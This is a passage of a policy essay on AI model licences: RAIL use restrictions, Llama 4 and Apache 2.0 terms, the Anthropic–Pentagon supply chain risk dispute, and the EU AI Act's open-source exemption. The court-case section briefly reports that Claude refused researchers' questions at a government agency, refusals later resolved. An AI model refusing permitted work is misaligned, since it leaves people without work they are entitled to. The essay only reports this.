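Villa thought in 2022 that RAIL might be the most important licence of the next three to five years. Use restrictions became common, but the companies behind the most prominent models mostly wrote their own instead of using the community's text.

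### The case for standard clauses

McDuff and colleagues argue that developers should stop writing these restrictions from scratch. They compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including those for BLOOM, StarCoder, Llama 2 and Falcon. Two of the researchers coded the clauses independently, and the team then reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Nearly all the licences restricted discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most addressed privacy. Only some covered health or military uses. Almost every clause prohibited a use outright, though a few had exceptions.

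Many of the restrictions overlap, so developers seem to want similar things, but users still have to read each licence to find the differences. The researchers fear that this will confuse people and weaken the licences' effect. They also oppose a single fixed text, because models carry different risks. A robotics developer they interviewed needed a clause about physical harm to people and property, which would have little relevance to a translation model. They propose "standardized customization", in which all licences share a core and developers add clauses from a menu.

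*Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, by Benjamin, Cambo and colleagues, describes the RAIL Initiative's online tool for producing these licences. A developer chooses an open, research-only or other RAIL, says whether it covers a model, source code or an application, and adds restrictions by category. The tool then produces the finished text with a creation date, a unique number and a record of the template version, and stores a copy in a central log.

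By May 2025 the tool offered ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. People had generated 308 licences in its first fourteen months, not counting obvious tests, and research-only licences were the most popular type. McDuff and colleagues found that about half of the users customised the clauses. Optional clauses about death and bodily harm were among the least chosen. The researchers thought this was because people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing either.

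The mandatory clauses are the closest the initiative has come to a minimum standard, but they bind only people who use the tool. The log could become a register if the initiative published it and someone checked the entries. At present it records which text a developer generated, and no one assesses whether the restrictions suit the model.

The engineering body IEEE has gone further towards written criteria. It began work in September 2019 and published a standard for responsible AI licensing in November 2024, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024). The standard (IEEE, 2024) describes the "required clauses" in any compliant licence and lets licensors add others. Danish Contractor, the lead author of the 2022 paper, chaired the working group.

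According to IEEE's project description, the standard will not require specific legal wording, so an assessor would have to judge whether differently worded clauses serve the same purpose. A certifier could reasonably do this, but no known scheme certifies licences against the standard. A certificate would show only that a licence contained the required kinds of clause, because the standard covers licences, not models.

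There may be some demand for such a label. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licences do not allow unethical uses. To apply that preference, PEReN would have to read each licence or rely on someone who had.

### Vague restrictions

Kate Downing, a lawyer who writes about open-source licensing, argued in July 2023 that vagueness "would likely make some of these restrictions unenforceable in a court of law". Kyle Mitchell, also a lawyer, replied in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023) that contract law has no such rule. He explains that courts strike down vague criminal laws because those laws bind people who never agreed to them. When a contract is unclear, he says, judges interpret it using dictionaries and evidence of what the parties meant.

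In rare cases a term is so unclear, and so important, that a court decides the parties never made a contract. The user then has no licence at all, which does not help someone who wanted to ignore the restriction. Mitchell adds that uncertainty deters cautious companies, and cites IBM's request for an exception to Crockford's licence.

Mitchell seems right about the law, but deterrence is a poor defence of an unclear restriction, because it works best on careful people. BigScience's final restriction is aimed at uses such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime, but its wording covers generating any information meant for use in the courts, policing, or "immigration or asylum processes". A refugee charity that used BLOOM, a multilingual model, to translate an asylum application would arguably break the licence. The charity's lawyer might advise against using the model, while a police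 contractor with more money might take the risk.

Villa raised a related problem on Sonar's site. Criminal and product liability laws often run to hundreds of pages, with thousands more of court interpretation, so a one-page version is likely to forbid some harmless uses and miss some harmful ones. BigScience's ban on medical advice, for instance, has no exception for a tool that doctors supervise, although some other licences have one. GitLab (2023) noted that RAIL-M also leaves open what happens when a restriction conflicts with a new AI law, but still considered the licence a net benefit.

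A certifier could help here even without testing any models. Reviewers could ask the drafter how a clause applies to cases like the refugee charity's, and reject the clause if it produced the wrong result. The OSI already rejects ambiguity that makes a material difference, but no RAIL has had to pass a comparable review.

### Who can enforce them

Even a clear restriction needs somebody with the right to enforce it. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Mitchell (2023) imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. The licence requires the company to make the restrictions enforceable but doesn't specify who can enforce them. Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company had to do so, or whether BigScience could sue the company for failing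 to act.

The wording about users is loose as well. Distributors must require their users "to comply" with the restrictions, but the text does not explicitly require users to agree to them. That could leave the licensor without a contract with those users, and a contract may be all it has to rely on.

Mitchell sketched a stronger licence that would settle these questions. Distributors would have to bind their users by contract, enforce the terms and report suspected violations to the original developer. People harmed by a forbidden use could enforce the restrictions themselves. Villa suggested something similar, borrowing from the third-party enforcement provisions of the Cryptographic Autonomy License. Giving victims the right to sue would help most where the licensor is a university team with no legal budget.

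Someone also has to discover the breach. Contractor and colleagues warned licensors to work out in advance how they would detect violations and to be ready for court or arbitration. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still considered tools for tracking whether users obey the restrictions "severely lacking". Software scanners can find a RAIL-licensed model inside a product but are much worse at showing what people do with it. Hidden markers in a model or its outputs may eventually help trace the model, but tracing it to a clinic would not show whether a doctor had checked its advice.

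The RAIL Initiative advises licensors to start with a friendly message, then ask the hosting platform to remove the offending model, and go to court only as a last resort. The duty to pass on the restrictions is easier to enforce than the restrictions themselves. Anyone can see when a reposted model lacks the required text, and the platform can act on that, but it can do little about a company that keeps the text and breaks the rules on its own computers.

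The initiative's examples of enforcement are all hypothetical. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues described such clauses as not yet "tested in court" and reported no lawsuit or takedown. The restrictions may still have worked, because the clearest sign of success would be a company quietly deciding against a forbidden project.

Villa expected the effect of use restrictions to vary with the user. Hospitals and makers of medical devices employ compliance staff, so a ban on medical advice would probably influence them. A ban on harassment would do almost nothing, because "serial harassers are not the type who read license agreements". Villa suggested that licences might instead require transparency, to help regulators. Under that requirement, a hospital could use the model for medical advice once it had disclosed how, whereas BigScience's licence prohibits that use.

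### Copyleft and accumulating restrictions

Use restrictions also clash with the best-known copyleft licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), which does not let distributors add their own restrictions. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that a developer whose project depends on GPL code may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL. BigScience avoided most of the problem by restricting only the model, not the code. However, nearly half of the licences made with the generator restricted source code, where the conflict is most likely.

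ccBitTorrent, a file-sharing program, shows how this can go wrong. Its documentation applies both version 2 of the GPL and a licence called "ccBT RAIL-AMS". The GPL lets users modify the program and distribute their versions. According to the same documentation, the RAIL does not permit distribution or derivatives, and it prohibits military use. A user cannot rely on both descriptions. The project even explains the A in the name as "Artifact", when under the naming convention it stands for applications, and nobody is responsible for correcting it.

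Mixing two RAILs causes a different problem, since the combined work will probably have to satisfy the stricter set of restrictions. Suppose a studio trains one model to imitate both a text generator under BigScience's licence and an image generator under CreativeML's. The studio would have to observe BigScience's ban on impersonation for the whole model, even though CreativeML's licence has no such ban. Villa asked whether every version of the attachment was in effect a separate licence.

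Standard clauses would help, because a project that combined ten sources with the same list of restrictions would have only one list to follow. Benjamin and colleagues hoped that software could use the numbers on generated licences to work out which restrictions apply to a combined project. They described this as a possibility, and it would cover only licences made with their tool, so somebody would still have to read the other RAILs. A certifier could reduce the number of different lists by approving only a few texts, as the OSI tries to limit near-identical licences, but it would have to refuse developers who wanted their own list.

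### The Free Software Foundation's objection

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) added the RAILs to its list of nonfree licences. Its main objection, in a statement reproduced by Tux Machines' *Licensing / Legal* (2026), is that any use restriction, however worthy its aim, limits the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The FSF said that it still received questions about RAILs, although they had "not gained much popularity". That description understates their use, since they cover tens of thousands of models, but it is consistent with their falling share.

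The RAIL Initiative does not dispute the classification. It states in its guidance, in capital letters, that these are not open-source licences, although it considers OpenRAILs "open" in a looser sense. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database that companies can use to check software licences, lists the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* under "Proprietary Free".

The FSF also complains that RAILs do not require developers to publish what users need to control a machine-learning system, such as the training inputs and source code. This is true, but Apache 2.0 doesn't require it either, and the FSF accepts Apache 2.0 as a free licence. The complaint is stronger as an objection to the word "responsible", because a company could withhold its data and training code, forbid thirteen harmful uses by other people, and release the model under a licence whose name suggests that the company's own conduct has met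 some standard.

In passages quoted by Slashdot, the FSF recommends other ways to reduce injustice, including public support for free software, strong copyleft licences, and entrusting copyrights to organisations with the money to enforce them. RAIL licensors could copy the last of these. A university team could assign its rights to a body that monitored complaints and brought cases, if a court accepted that there were rights to assign. The RAIL Initiative does not offer this, and tells licensors that it is not a law firm and provides no legal services.

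## Terms written by the developer: Llama, gpt-oss and closed services

A university team may lack the money to enforce a Responsible AI Licence. The largest AI companies have the money, but they mostly write their own terms or pick a standard licence, without needing outside approval. Their terms therefore cover both the harms each company wants to prevent and the business it wants to protect, sometimes in the same document.

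### Safety and commercial clauses in Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Anyone who clicks "I Accept", or uses or distributes any part of the models, agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The agreement gives them a free, worldwide right to use, modify and share the models as long as they follow Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, a list of banned uses. The table sorts the main clauses by whom they protect.

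| Clause | Document | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| No use for violence, fraud, malware, weapons or warfare | Policy | Other people |
| No removing of safety measures | Policy | Other people |
| Tell end users about known dangers | Policy | Users |
| No rights in multimodal models for people or companies based in the EU | Policy | Meta, from EU regulation |
| Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Licence | Meta, from competitors |
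| Display "Built with Llama", and start the names of derived models with "Llama" | Licence | Meta's brand |
| Anyone who sues over the models or their outputs loses the licence | Licence | Meta and other users, from infringement claims |
| Users cover Meta for third-party claims about their use | Licence | Meta |

Some of Meta's safety clauses are better drafted than BigScience's. Meta forbids only the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine, so a doctor may use Llama 4 where BigScience's licence would forbid it. Other clauses are just as loose. The policy bans uses related to operating critical infrastructure, so a water company could not be sure that using Llama to summarise its maintenance reports would comply. Meta can also permit a banned use for one customer by separate agreement, and the terms do not oblige it to tell anyone.

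A company above the 700-million threshold must ask Meta for a licence, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". Fortune (2023) described the same clause in Llama 2 as a move to lock out rivals. The licence sets no safety criteria for Meta to apply, which weakens any defence of the clause as a way to vet the largest deployers. Meta counts users only in the month before the release, so a company that passed 700 million users a month later would need no permission.

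The EU exclusion is in the safety policy, but its purpose seems to be commercial or legal. When Meta withheld an earlier multimodal model from the EU, it blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. The exclusion does not protect people in the EU from the model, because it does not apply to end users of a finished product. A start-up in Lyon may not build on the multimodal models, but people in Lyon may use an American app that contains them.

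Meta changes its Llama licence terms between versions. The Llama 2 licence bans people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 4 licence allows this, provided that the name of any resulting model they release begins with "Llama".

Meta may end the licence for a breach of any term, from omitting the "Built with Llama" notice to designing a weapon, and the user must then delete the models. The licence also ends automatically if the user brings certain lawsuits, under a clause broader than the one in OpenMDW-1.1 that drew much criticism at the OSI. An author who sued because Llama had reproduced parts of a book would lose the licence, even if the suit was a counterclaim. OpenMDW would let the author keep it either way.

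Meta has nevertheless presented Llama as open source since Llama 2. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the OSI's forum, one participant wanted the OSI to enforce its trademark by sending letters to people who misuse the term. The OSI's registered marks do not cover the words "open source", so such a letter to Meta would have little basis in trademark law.

### Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss and Gemma 4

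OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) introduces two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a licence the OSI had already approved, and a separate usage policy. The policy is two sentences long. In it, OpenAI says it aims for people to use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", and then tells users that they "agree to comply with all applicable law".

ModelGo's author had to give up this kind of duty during the OSI's review. OpenAI could keep it by putting it in a separate file and leaving the approved licence text unchanged. Kept separate, the duty has very little force. Apache 2.0 sets no such condition on use, and it requires people who redistribute a model to pass on the licence and certain notices, but not a separate policy. On Hugging Face, Kenan023214 removed the smaller model's policy file from a repository in *Delete USAGE_POLICY*, so people who download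 that copy will not see it. A certifier that checked only whether a release came with a usage policy would still pass gpt-oss.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* required anyone who redistributed a Gemma model to include its use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement covering it, which is almost exactly how BigScience's licence works. In spring 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that this is useful to developers because it gives them "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". Google could both impose and drop the restrictions without anyone else's consent.

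The best-known Chinese developers had already gone this way, DeepSeek with R1 and Alibaba with most of its Qwen models.

Incentives help to explain the pattern. A developer that adopts Apache 2.0 gets a licence that customers' lawyers already know and that appears on a list governments use. No comparable body recognises well-drafted use restrictions, so a developer that keeps one puts off some customers and gets no outside credit.

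### Usage policies for closed models

A closed model usually has a usage policy but no licence, because customers never receive a copy of the model. Databricks, which offers other companies' models to its customers, lists both a licence and an acceptable use policy for Llama 3.3. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lists a usage policy and marks the licence "N/A".

The usage policy works alongside technical controls. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these controls for Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and the commercial version also has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene in real time. Under the usage policy, customers promise not to use Claude for certain purposes. A developer that notices a breach can close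 the account.

An outside certifier could check some of this without the developer's help. It could read the public policy and keep dated copies, because the developer can change the text at any time. A certificate for a usage policy would have to name the version it covers and lapse when the developer edited the policy. The certifier could also buy an account, send the model several hundred requests for help with forbidden uses, and count the refusals. The result would hold for that version of the model and that kind of account.

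A certifier could not learn from outside how many accounts the developer had closed, how it handled complaints, or which customers had different terms. Terms can differ greatly between customers. By January 2026, the policy for companies supplying Claude to the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, and had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy. The news site The Intercept had to sue for the military's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The government released more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. A certifier would need the developer to share its contracts and enforcement records, and might have to promise not to publish them.

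Even full access to the company might not be enough for a certifier. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, runs on systems that Anthropic cannot see into. Its monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the software cannot block anything. Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The court called the limits on its use "purely contractual". Although Claude Gov is a closed model, Anthropic has much the same lack of control over it as a developer that has published its weights. Only the customer could show a certifier how it uses the model.

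### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

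The department had a reasonable objection to the restrictions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception. A general might well refuse to depend on such a call. But the department could have dealt with this by buying another model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

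Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

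Anthropic already held several government approvals, which it had obtained with the two restrictions in place. It had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of cloud security certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. These approvals did not help Anthropic defend the restrictions, because they concerned security and the government that granted them was also the customer that objected.

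### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had made the designation under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She also found no material dispute that the designation broke the statute, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. But she described the department as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The ruling therefore protected Anthropic's right to argue for its terms in public but did not oblige customers to accept them.

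On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers the risk that a supplier may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that this did not require bad intent. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes the opinion that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought the statute did require malice.

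The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. The law firm adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

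This reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants to certify safety terms. If motive is irrelevant, an independent finding that Anthropic's two limits were sensible would probably not have prevented its designation. The majority also noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". A certifier might reasonably prefer safeguards built into a model, since contract terms are hard to enforce, but a supplier that built them in would give the Pentagon more evidence of the kind the court accepted. The ruling covers only defence work and does not require other federal agencies to stop using Claude.

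### What followed the appeals ruling

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported it in a brief quoted by MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that no company can keep a commitment to safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

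While the ruling stands, some contractors may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the department tells them to. Anthropic can therefore lose customers over terms those customers never objected to. On 20 November, Michael was still blaming the terms. In a CNBC interview reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic does not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. That complaint covers more than the two restrictions at the centre of the litigation.

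Neither ruling depended on whether the restrictions were right. Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons was at least partly testable, and the department and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before they use it. An independent body could have tested the claim and published what it could of the results. The Pentagon might have ignored them, but Congress and other buyers would have had evidence besides the word of the supplier and the customer.

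Such a body might also have compared Anthropic's terms with those of its main competitor. OpenAI maintains that its own Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As described, those limits are close to the ones Anthropic refused to give up. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". The public cannot tell which company is right without the full wording of both contracts. An assessor with a security clearance could read them, but only with the consent of the Pentagon, which is a party to the dispute.

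## The EU AI Act's test for a free and open-source licence

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has to judge release terms, unlike the courts in the Anthropic case. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models have fewer duties if they publish a model under a "free and open-source licence". The legislators wanted to encourage open releases, and nobody presented this as a licence-approval scheme. But the legislators did not define the phrase, so someone had to decide which licences it covers.

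### What the exemption is worth

The rules apply to providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with about a billion parameters typically needs that much training, so the rules also cover models far smaller than the largest ones.

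The exemption has two parts. Article 53(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, removes two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) removes the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Neither part covers models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
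|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including test results | Exempt | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
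| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Does not apply | Applies |

The legislators reasoned that an open release already gives outsiders much of the information the documentation would contain. This does not hold for training data, since a developer can publish weights under a generous licence without disclosing where the text came from. Recital 104 of the Act gives this as the reason for keeping the requirements for a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

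Under the Act, an open licence is not a sufficient reason to excuse a model with systemic risk from its obligations. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. An open licence lets people use a model freely, but it doesn't affect whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

The exemption is therefore modest. It mainly spares developers paperwork and the need to appoint a representative, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years and stop acting for a provider that breaks the rules. But some of that paperwork concerns safety. An exempt developer need not keep evaluation results ready for regulators. It can also leave out acceptable use policies, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists among the things that providers must document for companies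 building on their models.

### The Commission's conditions

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office. The Office consulted the public for a month in spring 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them.

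The European Commission treats a licence as a grant of permissions under stated terms, and says open-source licensing "makes use of copyright" to spread a model widely. This description fits weights poorly if copyright does not cover them, but a developer that grants every permission it might be able to grant would probably still satisfy the Commission.

The licence must grant four rights, all of them required. Access means anyone interested can get the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may still check users' identities for security, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Use means the provider will not rely on its intellectual property rights to limit or charge for what people do with the model. The Commission accepts only restrictions on use that ensure attribution, or distribution under the same or comparable terms.

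The right to modify means that anyone may change the model freely. The last right is distribution, on which the provider may set limited conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Recipients should be able to release their own versions under other terms, including proprietary ones, unless the original licence is share-alike.

The model must also be free of charge, in a fairly broad sense. A developer loses the exemption if it charges commercial users but not academics, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. The Commission also counts collecting personal data as charging for the model, unless the data is used only for the model's security. A download page that gathered email addresses for marketing would disqualify the release, whatever its licence.

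The European Commission's reading of the Act allows optional paid support. *Recital 103*, in the Act's preamble, is stricter and counts paid "technical support or other services" related to a component as a way of monetising it. A company that gives away a model and sells support contracts is relying on the Commission's reading, and a court might take the stricter one.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights, information about the model's architecture, and information about its use. The usage information must cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and what a developer needs to build the model into a product.

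The Act requires much less than the OSI's Open Source AI Definition, since developers need not release the training code or a detailed description of the data. The French consultancy inno3's *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition minimalist and says it does not guarantee that anyone can replicate the model. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 failed the OSI's trial, but Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* reports that Phi models come under the MIT licence, which would easily pass the Commission's licence test.

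### Terms that disqualify a licence

The Commission gives four examples of restrictions that would make a licence fail:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that start above a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for particular uses

These examples rule out many models that people call open. Every research-only RAIL would fail, as would the licence for Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026. According to Clubic, the terms allow commercial use, but companies that offer the model as a service must buy a licence from Mistral.

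All four examples protect the developer's business or its control over the model. None is a ban on harmful uses, and the Commission deals with such bans separately.

### Restrictions for safety

After setting out the four rights, the European Commission adds that a licence "must generally permit use for any purpose", but that licensors may include "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage". These terms may cover only applications or domains where the use would pose "a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". The restrictions must be "proportionate to the risks being mitigated", rest on "objective, non-discriminatory criteria", and not unfairly target particular categories of users or other actors.

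This does not fit well with the Commission's account of use four paragraphs earlier, which accepts only restrictions about attribution and share-alike. The sensible reading is that the later passage is an exception, since it would otherwise have no effect. But the Commission does not call it one, and a company seeking the missing documentation could argue that the earlier passage was meant to be complete.

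The Commission added the exception for safety after the April 2025 draft. That draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), allowed conditions on use only to credit the provider and keep the terms of distribution the same or comparable. The Commission does not explain the addition in the final text.

A good argument for the exception for safety restrictions is that, without it, a developer that forbade people from using its model to build weapons would have more duties than one that allowed every use, which is an odd result for a law meant to protect safety. The main argument against it is that the legislators chose the phrase "free and open-source", which programmers already understood to exclude restrictions on use. The Act's preamble mentions conditions about credit and distribution but none about safety. If the Court of Justice adopted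 the narrower meaning, developers relying on the exception would lose their exemption.

The OSI would reject any of these restrictions under criterion 6, however narrow. The Commission instead has to assess how serious the risk is and whether the restriction goes further than it needs to. A certifier of responsible terms would assess the same things, but the Commission does so only to stop developers from restricting too much, so a developer that includes no safety terms passes more easily than one that drafts them carefully.

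### Apache 2.0, OpenRAIL and Llama

The table applies the conditions to three licences. The Commission has not published a ruling on any of them, so the results are an interpretation of its guidelines.

| Condition | Apache 2.0 | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for anyone | Yes | Yes | No, for multimodal models in the EU |
| Use for any purpose, apart from narrow safety terms | Yes | Doubtful | No |
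| Modification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distribution | Yes | Yes, with the restrictions attached | Yes, with the restrictions attached |
| No payment | Yes | Yes | Uncertain above the user threshold |
| Likely result | Qualifies | Open to dispute | Fails |

Apache 2.0 clearly passes the test, but the licence alone does not make a release exempt. The provider must also publish the required information and charge nothing, and a model with systemic risk is not exempt under any licence.

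Whether BigScience's licence passes the test depends on its thirteen use restrictions. The ban on exploiting minors would surely count as a proportionate safety term. The bans on medical advice and on uses in policing, courts and immigration address real dangers, but they also prohibit harmless uses, so they may not be proportionate. The ban on breaking any applicable law is not limited to a particular application or domain, so it hardly counts as specific.

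The Commission does not say whether one excessive restriction disqualifies the whole licence. One probably does, because the licence then withholds part of the right to use the model. If so, a long list of prohibitions is riskier for a developer than a short one, and standard clauses would be useful only if somebody had first checked that each was proportionate. An OpenRAIL with three or four narrow bans would be much more likely to qualify than BigScience's.

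Llama 4's licence fails the test because of its user threshold, not Meta's safety policy. The Commission's example describes the threshold almost exactly. Some of the policy's prohibitions are narrower than BigScience's and might well qualify as safety terms if the threshold were removed. The EU exclusion for multimodal models would still be a problem, because not everyone interested could use the model.

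Meta does not yet need to know whether Llama 4's licence passes the test, because it released the models in April 2025 and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It has since released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. Clubic reports that Meta published Muse Spark Open, the second open model in the series, under its own licence. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* links Meta's strategy to the exemption, but gives no evidence that the exemption was the reason for it.

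### No approval in advance

A provider decides for itself whether its licence qualifies. The Commission describes no application process for the exemption and no register of exempt models, and says that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary.

The Act gives providers a way to get a decision on whether a model poses systemic risk, but no comparable way to get one on whether a licence qualifies. A provider whose model passes the 10²⁵ threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is not dangerous enough for the extra duties. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. For providers unsure about their licence, the AI Office encourages informal contact.

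Suppose a small laboratory outside the EU releases a model under a licence with five safety restrictions. It concludes that all five are proportionate, so it writes no technical documentation and appoints no representative. A company that has built a product on the model disagrees and complains to the AI Office, as the Act allows. The Office can then demand information and, if it finds that one restriction is disproportionate, conclude that the laboratory has been in breach since the day of release. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

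The laboratory could point out that it had followed the guidelines in good faith, and the AI Office promises a proportionate approach. But a cautious developer would probably write the documentation anyway or switch to Apache 2.0, and in either case the exception for safety terms would do little for the people it was meant to help.

Licence stewards can't give developers much certainty either. PyTorch announced the first version of OpenMDW as "intended to be fully aligned" with the Act's references to free and open-source licences. It very likely is aligned, since it has no use restrictions, but the announcement is the steward's opinion of its own text.

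### Whether to rely on the OSI's list

The Commission could have avoided much of this uncertainty by accepting only OSI-approved licences, but its conditions do not mention the OSI. A participant in *Why and how to certify Open Source AI* had already argued that the Act's phrase could simply mean OSI-compliant licences, but that its broad wording could also arguably cover responsible AI licences. Since many developers were using those licences, the participant added, a legislator might sensibly want to exempt them too. The participant also predicted that the AI Office would come under pressure to include licences like Llama's. The Commission's conditions rule out a threshold like Llama's, but leave it unclear whether responsible AI licences qualify.

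The main argument for using the list is certainty. A developer can look up a licence in a minute, reviewers have already debated its wording in public, and officials would not have to decide how dangerous medical advice is. The G7 ministers direct readers to the same list, so a company could use one answer in several countries.

The OSI, however, is a private body that answers to no EU institution. If it decided which licences qualify, it would determine who owes legal duties to European regulators. Its delays would also leave developers waiting. Anyone using ModelGo would have been left without an answer, although the licence's latest text contains nothing that the Commission's conditions appear to forbid.

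The two tests can also give different results for an approved licence. The Cryptographic Autonomy License includes a duty to let users have their own data. This duty is neither attribution nor share-alike, and on a strict reading of the Commission's account of use, it could count as a disallowed restriction. The list of approved licences could settle only the licence question, because the OSI does not check whether a developer charges for a model or has published the required information.

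Ideally, the Commission would presume that an OSI-approved licence qualifies and assess other licences individually. Most open-weight developers would then know that their licence qualifies, since the most common choices, Apache 2.0 and MIT, are OSI-approved. A developer with narrow safety terms could still argue that its licence qualifies. The Commission has said it will revise the guidelines as it gains experience, so it could add this approach without changing the Act.

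### Enforcement and amendment in late 2026

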